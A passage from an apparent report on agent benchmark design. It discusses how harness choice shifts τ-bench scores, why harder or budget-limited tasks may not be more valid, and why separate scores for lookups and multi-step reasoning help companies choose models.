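The report should also describe the software around the model. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues switched between τ-bench's four built-in ways of running a model, the same model's average score changed by up to 0.267. They used only 15 tasks per combination, so some of this change may be noise. Researchers who haven't tested the software's effect should describe a score as the performance of the model and software together.

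### Objections to harder benchmarks

Making a benchmark harder doesn't make it more valid. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues had to exclude a ComtradeBench task because it required models to write out 750 records, more than a single submission could hold. Every model they ran on it did badly only because the task was impossible.

Even a solvable task can be hard for reasons other than the reasoning it is meant to test. Keren and colleagues extended τ²-bench with new combinations of tools, vaguer and less cooperative customers, and misleading database records. Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. The original scores therefore don't hold under harder conditions, but it's unclear from the drop alone how much of the new difficulty lies in choosing the next call. A designer can measure that by changing one feature at a time, as in the redesigned trip.

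A second objection is that artificial limits distort behaviour. ZebraArena's results support this, since some models given a budget stopped asking questions they needed to ask. But deployed systems also have limits, because calls cost money and customers expect answers within a reasonable time. A designer can reduce the distortion by basing the limit on a working solution and testing several limits as well as no limit. If a model's accuracy drops with a limit that allows enough calls for a sound method, the designer should check whether the model ran out of calls or stopped early, since stopping early may be a reaction to the limit itself.

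Finally, many deployed tasks are simple lookups. A company that needs only lookups should test them directly, because its work may involve nothing like the notes and limits in the redesigned trip.

A single score can mislead a company that has a mix of tasks. Suppose 90% of its requests are simple lookups, which a model handles correctly 98% of the time, and the rest require reasoning between calls, which the model gets right half the time. The model's overall score is 93.2%, but nearly three-quarters of its failures come from the smaller group. With separate scores for the two groups, the company could use the model for lookups and send the remaining requests to a stronger model or a person.
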